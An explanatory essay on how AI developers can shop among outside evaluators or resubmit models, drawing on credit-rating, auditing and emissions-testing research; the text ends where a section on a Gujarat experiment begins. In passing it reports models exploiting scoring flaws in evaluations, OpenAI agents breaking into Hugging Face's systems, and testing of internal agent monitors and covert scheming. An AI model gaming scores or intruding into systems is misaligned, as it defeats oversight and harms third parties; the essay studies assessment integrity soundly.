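# Evaluator shopping and re-submission in third-party assessments of frontier AI models

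## Who assesses frontier AI models and who chooses the assessor

In a third-party assessment, an outside organisation (the evaluator) examines an AI model or the company that built it. The evaluator might investigate whether the model can help a novice grow a pathogen, whether it deceives its users, or whether the company would notice if it did. Most of the debate concerns "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

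The developer normally picks the evaluator, so a company that dislikes a finding can look for a different evaluator, or alter the model and try again. Evaluator shopping means choosing or changing evaluators to get a better result, whether before or after a first assessment. Re-submission means submitting the same model, or a changed one, for assessment again, to the same evaluator or another. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want standard terms of engagement for AI partly to prevent shopping.

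### From contract to release

An assessment begins with a contract in which the developer and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator will test, what access it will have and for how long, and what it may publish. The two parties almost always negotiate these terms privately and case by case, according to Brundage and colleagues, and regulators and the public rarely see them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model queries and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the internals and lets them retrain the model to see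 what it could be made to do. Most evaluators get only black-box access, and only for a short time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had a similar experience with OpenAI's Astra model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed on five business days but SecureBio received four. It cut the scope of its work to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

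Test results depend on many technical choices the evaluator makes, including how much computation to spend and which "harness" to use (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When the UK institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task a model can complete, first estimated about 13 hours of human work for GPT-5.4. After reviewers excluded runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two honest evaluators can therefore report quite different results for the same model, so a developer can benefit from choosing between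 them.

The assessor then drafts its findings, and the developer comments on them. In the workflow that Brundage and colleagues propose, the developer may correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions, and the auditor records the developer's objections. The difficulty is allowing these comments without letting the developer negotiate the conclusion. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

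Developers usually publish outside findings as a few lines or pages in the "system card", the document that accompanies a new model. Some evaluators also post full reports on their own sites. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it reports outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which gives it considerable discretion over what to include. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing, but Brundage and colleagues point out that it does not name the testers.

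The developer decides whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before that decision. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. Some re-submission is therefore an intended part of the process. Developers would have less reason to fix a model if they could never resubmit it.

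### Models and companies, measurements and verdicts

Outside assessors can test one version of a model or audit a company's practices, such as who can approve a release, how well it guards its models against theft, and whether its monitoring works. Until recently, they mostly tested models, often the final version shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for risks that arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, well before there was a final version to test.

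Company-level work has grown since then. METR based its risk report on companies rather than particular releases. In October and November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new weaknesses.

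A measurement also differs from a verdict. METR's 6 hours for GPT-5.4 is a measurement, and it becomes a pass or a fail only when someone sets a limit. OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) leans toward verdicts, with evaluators who verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Much current work falls between the two. The criteria for passing are often implicit, Brundage and colleagues write, and the threshold for a "dangerous" capability differs between organisations.

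Buck, a Redwood researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, thinks the field confuses two jobs that need different skills. One is generating facts, such as by testing hacking ability, and the other is analysing evidence, as METR did when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. He doubts that the same organisation should always do both.

These differences affect which evaluator a developer would choose if it were shopping for a good result. A developer that wants a low measured level of danger would favour an evaluator with a small computing budget or a weak harness. One that wants a favourable verdict would do better with an evaluator that sets an easy threshold or interprets ambiguous evidence generously, even if its measurements are excellent. In a company audit, the developer would look for an auditor willing to limit the audit to its well-run departments.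 The differences also affect re-submission, because a developer can retrain a model in weeks and present it as a new one, whereas a company that fails an audit of its safety culture has to return as more or less the same company.

### What the developer decides

Developers largely decide who assesses their models, what the assessment covers, when it happens and how much of it the public sees. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this flexibility. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers engaging outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The argument has some merit, since a specialist in biological risk is the wrong choice for a test of deception, and testing an unfinished model can give misleading results. But a developer could also use this discretion to avoid a bad result.

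In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, while METR examines alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

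Critics focused on OpenAI's control over the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves individual team members, can choose which staff they speak to, and may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot fell short of that promise, but calls the partners credible and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of it.

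In this episode, the developer chose the evaluators and kept some control over what they could see. This was not evaluator shopping, since a company looking for an easy pass would be unlikely to choose METR and Apollo, but a company with worse intentions would have the same powers.

### A small pool, and what it depends on

There are few evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate the whole dedicated workforce at perhaps a few hundred full-time people. As of January 2026, they estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less. They call these figures approximate, and the METR figure is probably out of date. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes several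 hires, and AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August.

The work is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues guess, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous scrutiny several million a year. Even a well-funded evaluator can examine only a small part of a laboratory's work. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. One security executive objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. His point about the number of people is hard to dispute, although he works for a security vendor.

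A shortage of evaluators can make shopping harder, because a developer that falls out with one specialist in deception has few others to turn to, and people in so small a field may well notice the switch. But the pool is growing, and some newcomers have business ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that, as NPR noted, already had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to companies.

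Evaluators depend on AI companies for access to models as well as for money. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free computation. METR has disclosed, in a passage quoted by NPR, that such benefits give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models loses much of what makes its work distinctive. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a ban on payment by result is necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluator may still suspect that its next contract or access to the next model depends on a favourable finding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

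Some evaluators feel this pressure less than others. Buck writes that losing official ties with developers would inconvenience Redwood but not threaten its existence. The pressure can also reach people inside the developer. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and cites violations of its rules on sensitive information.

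More than a hundred researchers and practitioners have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and no reward that depends on their findings. The signatories also want each company to embed several evaluators and let them share their disagreements. That would make evaluator shopping harder to hide, because a lenient report would appear alongside others.

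### Four ways to change the result

An assessment is adverse if it finds that a model or practice fails a stated criterion or recommends against release, and favourable if it finds that the model or practice meets the criterion. An assessment that reports only a score is neither adverse nor favourable.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help toward a biological weapon. Evaluator A would spend weeks and a large budget trying to get the model to give such help, while Evaluator B would ask it a short set of questions.

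The developer might hire evaluator B from the start because it expects B to be lenient. In that case there is no adverse assessment and the developer never switches evaluators, so a rule about switching would not apply. To an outsider, the choice looks the same as hiring B for its price or availability.

A developer might instead hire evaluator A, receive an adverse assessment, and take the unchanged model to evaluator B. This is the most familiar form of shopping, but a developer would also do this if A had made a mistake, as evaluators sometimes do. Charnock and colleagues warn that limited access and time can lead evaluators to overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities as well as to miss them.

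A developer can also change evaluator after a favourable assessment, engaging B for the next round after A passes its model. B may catch what A overlooked, but a developer that expects its next model to do worse also has a reason to leave A while relations are good and before there is an adverse finding to explain. A rule against changing evaluator could therefore apply after an adverse result or after a favourable one, and the two versions would cover different conduct.

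Finally, the developer might change the model after an adverse assessment and resubmit it to A or B. If the change removes the dangerous ability, the process has worked, but if the developer has only trained the model to do well on A's questions, the danger remains and the record looks better. This could happen in practice, since Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. Returning to A at least puts the new version before people who know what was wrong with the old one, whereas B may not know that an earlier version existed.

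## How choosing among evaluators produces false passes

Evaluator shopping can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest and competent, because every evaluator sometimes makes mistakes. A false pass is a favourable assessment of a model that does not meet the criterion. Suppose each evaluator gives an unsafe model a false pass with probability a, and that evaluators' mistakes are independent, so one evaluator's error does not make the next evaluator's error any more or less likely. One evaluator correctly fails the model with probability 1 − a, and N evaluators all fail it with probability (1 − a)^N. A developer that may try N evaluators, and needs only one favourable result, therefore gets a false pass with probability

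1 − (1 − a)^N.

If a is 10%, the developer's chance is 10% with one evaluator, 19% with two, 27.1% with three and 65% with ten.

The effect on the public depends on how many models are unsafe before testing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and each evaluator passes 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If each developer gets one evaluator, 720 safe models and 20 unsafe ones pass, so 2.7% of the passed models are unsafe. If each developer can try up to three evaluators, stopping at the first pass, about 799 safe models and 54 unsafe ones pass, and the unsafe share rises to 6.4%. With unlimited attempts, every model would eventually pass, so the unsafe share would be 20%, the same as before testing, and a pass would carry no information.

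The extra attempts also allow 79 safe models to pass after the first evaluator wrongly failed them. The calculation overstates the harm if evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, a second or third attempt would not help the developer, and the chance of a false pass would stay at 10%.

The formula does not include the developer's motives, so a developer that switches evaluators because it sincerely believes the first one made a mistake has the same chance of a false pass as one that switches only to get a pass.

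### When some evaluators are stricter than others

If evaluators differ, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N), where aᵢ is evaluator i's false-pass rate. Suppose three evaluators pass 2%, 8% and 20% of unsafe models, so the average is still 10%, and each still passes 90% of safe models. A developer that tries all three gets an unsafe model through 27.9% of the time, barely more than if each evaluator passed 10% of unsafe models. But a developer that knows which evaluator is most lenient can go there first and succeed 20% of the time in one attempt. If every developer did this, 5.3% of passed models would be unsafe, compared with 2.7% if evaluators were assigned at random. Most of the damage from shopping can therefore occur even if no developer switches evaluators.

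Readers who know how strict each evaluator is can correct for this. In the same example, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.6% after a pass from the strictest evaluator and 5.3% after a pass from the most lenient. A developer then has to weigh the chance of passing against how much the pass will be worth.

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this trade-off in three stages. First, the sponsor of an idea, such as an author or the owner of a technology, chooses a certifier. Some certifiers sympathise more with sponsors, while others care more about quality for users. The certifier then studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, and may demand changes to its price or features. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the proposal, but its endorsement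 makes users more willing to adopt it or pay for it.

They found that sponsors of more attractive proposals choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. The illustrative evaluators show why. Suppose customers will accept a model only if its chance of being unsafe is below 5%. A developer whose models are unsafe one time in ten can use the most lenient evaluator, because a pass from it lowers the chance to 2.4%. A developer whose models are unsafe half the time has to use the strictest, because a pass from either of the others would leave the chance above 5%. Choosing a lenient evaluator is therefore weak evidence that a developer has something to hide, since it may just mean that customers already trust the developer.

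In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found that, among bodies that set technical standards, those friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to receive the better standards.

Lerner and Tirole are also sceptical of regulation. In their analysis, regulation cannot improve on private choices when a proposal is mildly attractive, and partial regulation makes society worse off when the proposal is attractive. But they assume that users adopt a proposal based on what they expect to gain from it. An unsafe AI model could harm people who never chose to use it, so the argument against regulation is weaker for AI models.

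Evaluators may also become less strict in response to shopping. Klerman and Reilly (2016), in *Forum Selling*, argue that when plaintiffs can choose their court, judges who want more cases have a reason to make the law friendlier to plaintiffs. An evaluator that wants more work from developers could similarly be tempted to relax its standards, which would raise its rate of false passes over time.

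### When readers cannot see every attempt

To interpret a pass, the reader needs to know both how strict the evaluator is and how many others the developer tried first. The table uses the same 1,000 illustrative models, with three equally strict evaluators, and groups the passes by how many evaluators the developer had already tried.

| History of the model | Safe models | Unsafe models | Share unsafe |
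|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Failed once, then passed | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Failed twice, then passed | 7 | 16 | 69% |
| All passes together | 799 | 54 | 6.4% |

A model that failed once and then passed is as likely to be unsafe as a model nobody has tested, because the two results cancel out. After two failures and a pass, it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. A reader who sees only the final pass cannot tell how many failures came before it. If the reader knows that developers may try up to three times, the best available estimate of the chance that a passing model is unsafe is 6.4%, which is too high for most models and much too low for a few. A reader who does not know about the earlier attempts will assume the chance is 2.7%.

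Economists first studied this problem in credit ratings, where the issuer of a bond or other security pays an agency to rate it and can often keep an unwelcome rating private. In an influential 2009 analysis, Skreta and Veldkamp assumed that each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, with some random error. The issuer collects several forecasts and publishes the highest, which investors take at face value. The published forecast is then too high on average, even though no agency has inflated its forecast, because the highest of several forecasts usually has a favourable error.

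The size of this bias depends on how noisy the forecasts are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the higher of two forecasts exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the highest of three by 0.85. When an asset is easy to value, the standard deviation is small and issuers gain little from shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, but shopping became worthwhile only when assets became more complex and agencies began to disagree.

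The assumption that investors are naive is the weak point. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found that investors demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings, so they seem to have been at least partly aware of the problem.

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, asked whether shopping would still do harm if investors fully understood it. In their analysis, an issuer is considering a project that may be good or bad. The average project loses money, so nobody will fund one without a favourable rating. Two agencies sell ratings of either high or low, which are honest but sometimes wrong. The issuer initially knows no more about the project than investors do. It can buy one rating, look at it, decide whether to buy the other, and then choose which to publish.

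If investors can see which ratings an issuer has bought, the issuer gains nothing by hiding one. Investors assume that any unpublished rating is low, because the issuer would have published a high one. The issuer might as well publish every rating, and only projects that the evidence supports get funded. This happens even without a rule that forces the issuer to publish its ratings.

If investors cannot see which ratings an issuer buys, a single high rating could mean that the issuer bought only one, or that it bought two and hid the worse one. Because a second rating may not exist, investors cannot assume that it was low. Issuers therefore have reason to buy a second rating, since a high one raises the price and investors never learn about a low one. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that if the second rating is cheap enough to produce, no stable outcome is efficient. Issuers may buy ratings that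 cost more than they are worth to society, or fund projects they know are likely to lose money. In one stable outcome, issuers seek a second rating only after the first comes back low, much like a developer that leaves evaluator A for evaluator B.

In the paper's numerical example, 40% of projects are good and each rating is correct 90% of the time. If issuers hid no ratings, a project with one high rating would fail about 14% of the time. But in the stable outcome the paper calculates, issuers with a high first rating buy a second 68% of the time and publish it only if it is also high. A project with one published high rating then fails about 29% of the time. Investors know this and pay less for such projects, so they do not lose money on average. They still fund bad projects because they cannot tell which issuers are hiding a low rating.

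Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that regulators should require issuers to disclose that they obtained a preliminary rating. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it. Charging for every rating up front, whether or not the issuer publishes it, would reduce shopping but not eliminate it.

They also found that the agencies benefit from secrecy, because they can charge more for a rating that the issuer can hide. Issuers are worse off, because they cannot prove that they have not shopped and so have to accept a lower price. By the same logic, a developer that used only one evaluator would gain from a public register of assessments, since it could show that its pass was not the best of several.

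### Trying an easier evaluator after a rejection

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) reached a less favourable conclusion about disclosure in *Fear of Rejection?*. Their main example is academic publishing, where an author often submits a paper to a leading journal and, after a rejection that few people hear about, sends it to a less selective one.

In one analysis, a product's quality is high, low or abysmal, and at first neither the seller nor the buyers know which. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lenient one passes everything that is not abysmal. Neither makes mistakes. The seller can try one certifier at a time, and each delay leaves it worse off. An ambitious seller tries the strict certifier first, while a cautious seller goes straight to the lenient one. Buyers usually do not learn about rejections, but they sometimes find out by accident.

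No pass is false in this setting, because a product with a lenient pass is not abysmal. But a lenient pass carries a stigma, since buyers suspect that the strict certifier has already rejected the product. Suppose half of all products that are not abysmal are of high quality, and that buyers never learn of rejections. If every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, a product with a lenient pass has a 50% chance of being high quality. If half of the sellers try the strict certifier first, their high-quality products pass there and never reach the lenient certifier, so the chance falls to a third. If all sellers try the strict certifier first, it falls to zero. The stigma gives more sellers a reason to try the strict certifier first, which increases the stigma.

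Making every application public would discourage ambitious sellers from trying the strict certifier, because a rejected product could no longer pass for one that had gone straight to the lenient certifier. Farhi and colleagues find that sellers as a group never lose from this disclosure and sometimes gain, because it can remove the stigma. Disclosure could help or hurt buyers. They could end up knowing less about quality because fewer sellers would try the strict certifier, although Farhi and colleagues add that the case for disclosure would be stronger if buyers were naive.

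This is a serious objection to requiring developers to publish every adverse assessment. The requirement would make passes more informative, as Sangiorgi and Spatt argue, but it could also lead developers to avoid the evaluators most likely to find something wrong. The two analyses differ partly because Sangiorgi and Spatt assume that rating agencies are equally accurate and apply the same standard, so an issuer has no easier agency to turn to. AI developers can often find an easier evaluator. A disclosure rule would therefore work better alongside some control over which evaluator the developer uses first.

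Farhi and colleagues also explain why strict certifiers are unlikely to publish rejections voluntarily. Publishing them would deter applicants, and even a strict certifier with no competitors does better by keeping them private. The same is true of certifiers that charge nothing and want only a larger share of the market. The incentive for secrecy exists because sellers can choose their certifier, whether or not they pay for it. METR's refusal to accept payment for risk assessments removes one conflict of interest, but on this argument it would not remove the incentive to keep rejections private.

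### How well these theories fit AI evaluators

The assumption that readers cannot see every attempt fits AI well, because contracts are largely private and system cards can be selective. But accidental disclosure is probably more likely than in the bond market because the field is so small.

AI assessments are also noisy, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory requires. Even a single evaluator's estimate can shift a great deal, as METR's did for GPT-5.4. *Fear of Rejection?* assumes that certifiers make no errors, which is much less realistic. When assessments report only scores, a developer can collect several and publish the most reassuring one, without having to find an evaluator that will pass its model.

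There are few evaluators and audits are expensive, so two or three attempts at a full assessment are more plausible than ten. However, a developer could use short preliminary tests to find out cheaply which evaluator is likely to be lenient.

Farhi and colleagues find that impatient sellers are more likely to skip the strict certifier, because a rejection would delay them. The theory suggests that AI developers racing to release a model would likewise tend to choose a lenient evaluator from the start.

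The theories fit less well on what the developer knows. Sangiorgi and Spatt's issuer knows no more than its investors until it buys a rating, whereas an AI developer has usually tested its own model extensively before an outsider sees it. The developer may know about a particular weakness and choose an evaluator whose tests are unlikely to find it. That evaluator could then be far more likely to give this model a false pass than its average rate implies, and the best-of-N formula would understate the danger. Farhi and colleagues consider a version in which sellers know their own chances. The confident sellers go to the strict certifier and the others to the lenient one, so a developer's willingness to face a strict evaluator would suggest confidence in its model.

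The developer also has more to lose than the issuer in Sangiorgi and Spatt's analysis, who sells the project and leaves the market before anyone learns whether it was good. An AI developer stays in business and suffers if its model causes a disaster. This should restrain it somewhat, but much less if it expects others to bear most of the harm.

Perhaps the largest difference is that the people an unsafe AI model might harm often have no dealings with the developer and no price to negotiate. Investors lose their own money if they misjudge a rating, so they have a strong reason to be suspicious, and they can protect themselves by paying less. Even if everyone discounted a suspicious pass correctly, an unsafe model could still be on the market. In these theories, a product without a convincing certificate does not sell at all, whereas a frontier developer generally decides for itself whether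 to release a model. The developer therefore has less need to shop for a pass, but public scepticism cannot provide the protection that investors' scepticism provides in the bond market.

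## What happened where the assessed party could choose

Economists who study credit ratings distinguish shopping from catering. A client shops when it leaves a strict assessor for a lenient one, which can happen even if every assessor keeps to its own standard. An assessor caters when it lowers its standard to keep clients.

A bar on changing evaluator after an adverse assessment mainly addresses shopping, because the client cannot escape the finding by hiring another evaluator. It does little about assessors that avoid making adverse findings. The bar might make an assessor slightly more willing to report one, since the client could not leave immediately afterwards. But a client that expects bad news could leave before the finding is final, and other clients might avoid an assessor known to be strict. The value of such a bar therefore depends partly on whether shopping or assessor leniency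 is more common.

### Company audits

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The auditor may issue a clean opinion or an unfavourable one, such as a "going-concern" opinion, which warns that the company may not survive the next year. A company that switches auditor after an unfavourable opinion may well receive another even if shopping works, because such a company is often in real trouble. Its old auditor might have been even more likely to issue a warning.

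In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) predicted the opinion that each British company in his data would have received had it made the opposite choice about whether to keep or switch its auditor. Suppose a struggling company has an 80% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stays and a 60% chance if it switches. Switching helps such companies, even though most of them will still receive an unfavourable opinion. Lennox found that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often had they made the opposite choice, so they do seem to shop successfully.

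His method also covers companies that kept their auditor, since keeping a lenient auditor can be as useful as leaving a strict one. A ban on changing auditors would not affect these companies. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) also counts staying with an amenable auditor as shopping.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) studied US companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. On that estimate, a ban on all auditor changes would mostly affect companies that were not shopping.

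The dismissals motivated by shopping also came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, probably because by then the company had a better idea of what the auditor would write. If so, many companies shop before the auditor issues an unfavourable opinion, and a rule that applied only after that would come too late.

Later research found similar behaviour in some other settings. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies. They found successful shopping between audit firms but none between individual partners, the senior auditors who sign the opinions. Earlier research in China had found shopping between partners as well. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that companies also shopped successfully for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where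 audit firms faced strong competition.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US rules on auditor independence in 2002, but it does not seem to have ended opinion shopping. Compliance Week describes a study of more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, in which opinion shopping was associated with lower audit quality and a greater likelihood of audit reporting failures. This is stronger evidence of harm than a more favorable opinion alone, because the more favorable opinion may be correct.

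The main weakness of Lennox's method is that nobody can observe the opinion a company did not receive, so researchers have to predict it. That prediction can be wrong if the company and its auditors know something the researchers do not. A company might also move to an auditor who understands its business better, and the improved opinion would look like successful shopping. Queen's University's *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. Their going-concern opinions improved, but the researchers attributed the moves more to seeking expertise than to wanting to hide bad news. The companies tended to move to larger offices with relevant specialists.

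The same ambiguity appears in research on executive pay. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* examined large British companies from 2002 to 2008. Executives received larger salary rises in the year their company replaced its main pay consultant, and more of their pay came as bonuses and less as shares. Executives at companies that only hired more consultants did not receive larger rises. These results fit opinion shopping, but a board that had already decided to raise pay might also have chosen a new consultant to help it do so.

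### Garages and laboratories

In New York, drivers choose which private garage carries out the emissions test their car must pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at a higher rate and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

Drivers leave garages that fail them, and garages that could easily lose drivers fail fewer cars. The researchers argue that the pressure to pass cars is especially strong when garages cannot compete freely on price, because leniency is then one of the few other things they can offer. AI evaluators that do not charge developers cannot compete on price either, but they can still compete on expertise and reputation.

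With so many tests, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a pass rate is only indirect evidence of leniency. Garages in crowded areas might test cleaner cars, for example, and one cannot tell from the rate alone which cars should have failed.

Laboratories that test legal cannabis face a similar temptation, because growers choose the laboratory and a high reported potency can help sell the product. Jikomes and Zoorob (2018) found that some licensed laboratories in Washington State reported systematically higher potency than others, even after allowing for other differences that might explain the gap. This gives growers a reason to shop, but it does not show that they did, or that any laboratory inflated its results on purpose, since laboratories had no universal testing method to follow.

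### Credit ratings

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of corporate bonds, and many policymakers believed that more competition would improve the quality of ratings. The growth of a third agency, Fitch, made it possible to test this belief. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its growth varied widely between industries. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in transport.

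Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this variation to examine the ratings issued by Moody's and S&P. As Fitch's share of an industry grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the yields investors demanded and worse at predicting default. In one of their calculations, companies with a low S&P rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high one when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

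Shopping is a poor explanation for these results. Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, so issuers were not dropping one of them when it was strict. The individual bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from the older agencies, which is the opposite of the pattern across industries. Becker and Milbourn suggest that Fitch's arrival reduced the older agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations for accuracy.

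The study cannot prove that competition caused the decline, because Fitch chose which industries to enter. Becker and Milbourn controlled for fixed differences between industries and for changes common to every industry in a given year. They also repeated the analysis using growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 share alone, which later events could not affect. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) added a control for unobserved features of each industry and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition lowers the quality of corporate bond ratings is therefore suggestive at best.

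*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested the two explanations directly using collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in slices. The safest slice is paid first and usually carries the top rating, AAA. Investors lost enormous sums on AAA-rated CDOs in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

Among 2,790 CDOs, those rated by both agencies did worse than those rated by only one. After allowing for the type of asset, the year of issue and the return that investors demanded, the odds that a CDO with one rating would breach its default conditions were about 37% of the odds for a CDO on which both agencies agreed. If issuers had been shopping among agencies that kept to their standards, the CDOs with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because a single rating may mean that another agency refused. Investors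 seem to have reasoned this way, since they demanded a slightly higher return on CDOs with only one rating.

Griffin and colleagues then looked at 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default for the same assets differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how likely those assets were to default together differed by 57%. Yet the agencies almost always gave their AAA ratings to the same slices.

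They reached this agreement partly by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's model, S&P raised its own figure about 7% above what its model supported. When S&P's assumptions about the assets were more generous by the same amount, Moody's made an adjustment of about 3.5%. The agencies later downgraded CDOs with large adjustments more severely, which suggests that the adjustments were not justified by anything the agencies knew that their models left out.

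This is good evidence of catering, but it has gaps. Only about 11% of the CDOs had a single rating, and issuers may have sought two ratings for their weaker deals. The data also omit both CDOs that issuers abandoned after a discouraging preliminary rating and agencies that issuers tried and then dropped.

Former Moody's managers also described shopping. Griffin and colleagues quote testimony from Eric Kolchinsky, who led a team that rated CDOs. He was able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal, and the banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted from another agency. Gary Witt, another former manager, testified that banks were willing to threaten to drop an agency to get their way in a dispute. Such a threat can produce catering without any client leaving, so the number of clients who switch is a poor measure of the pressure on assessors.

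Banks could also change the product. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, as saying that a bank that disagreed with the agency could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". The first option corresponds to re-submitting an AI model, and the second to evaluator shopping.

### The Gujarat experiment

These studies all observe a market and try to infer what would have happened under different conditions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the conditions themselves, working with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain highly polluting factories there must submit an independent audit every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's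 air and water emissions, and reports the readings to the regulator.

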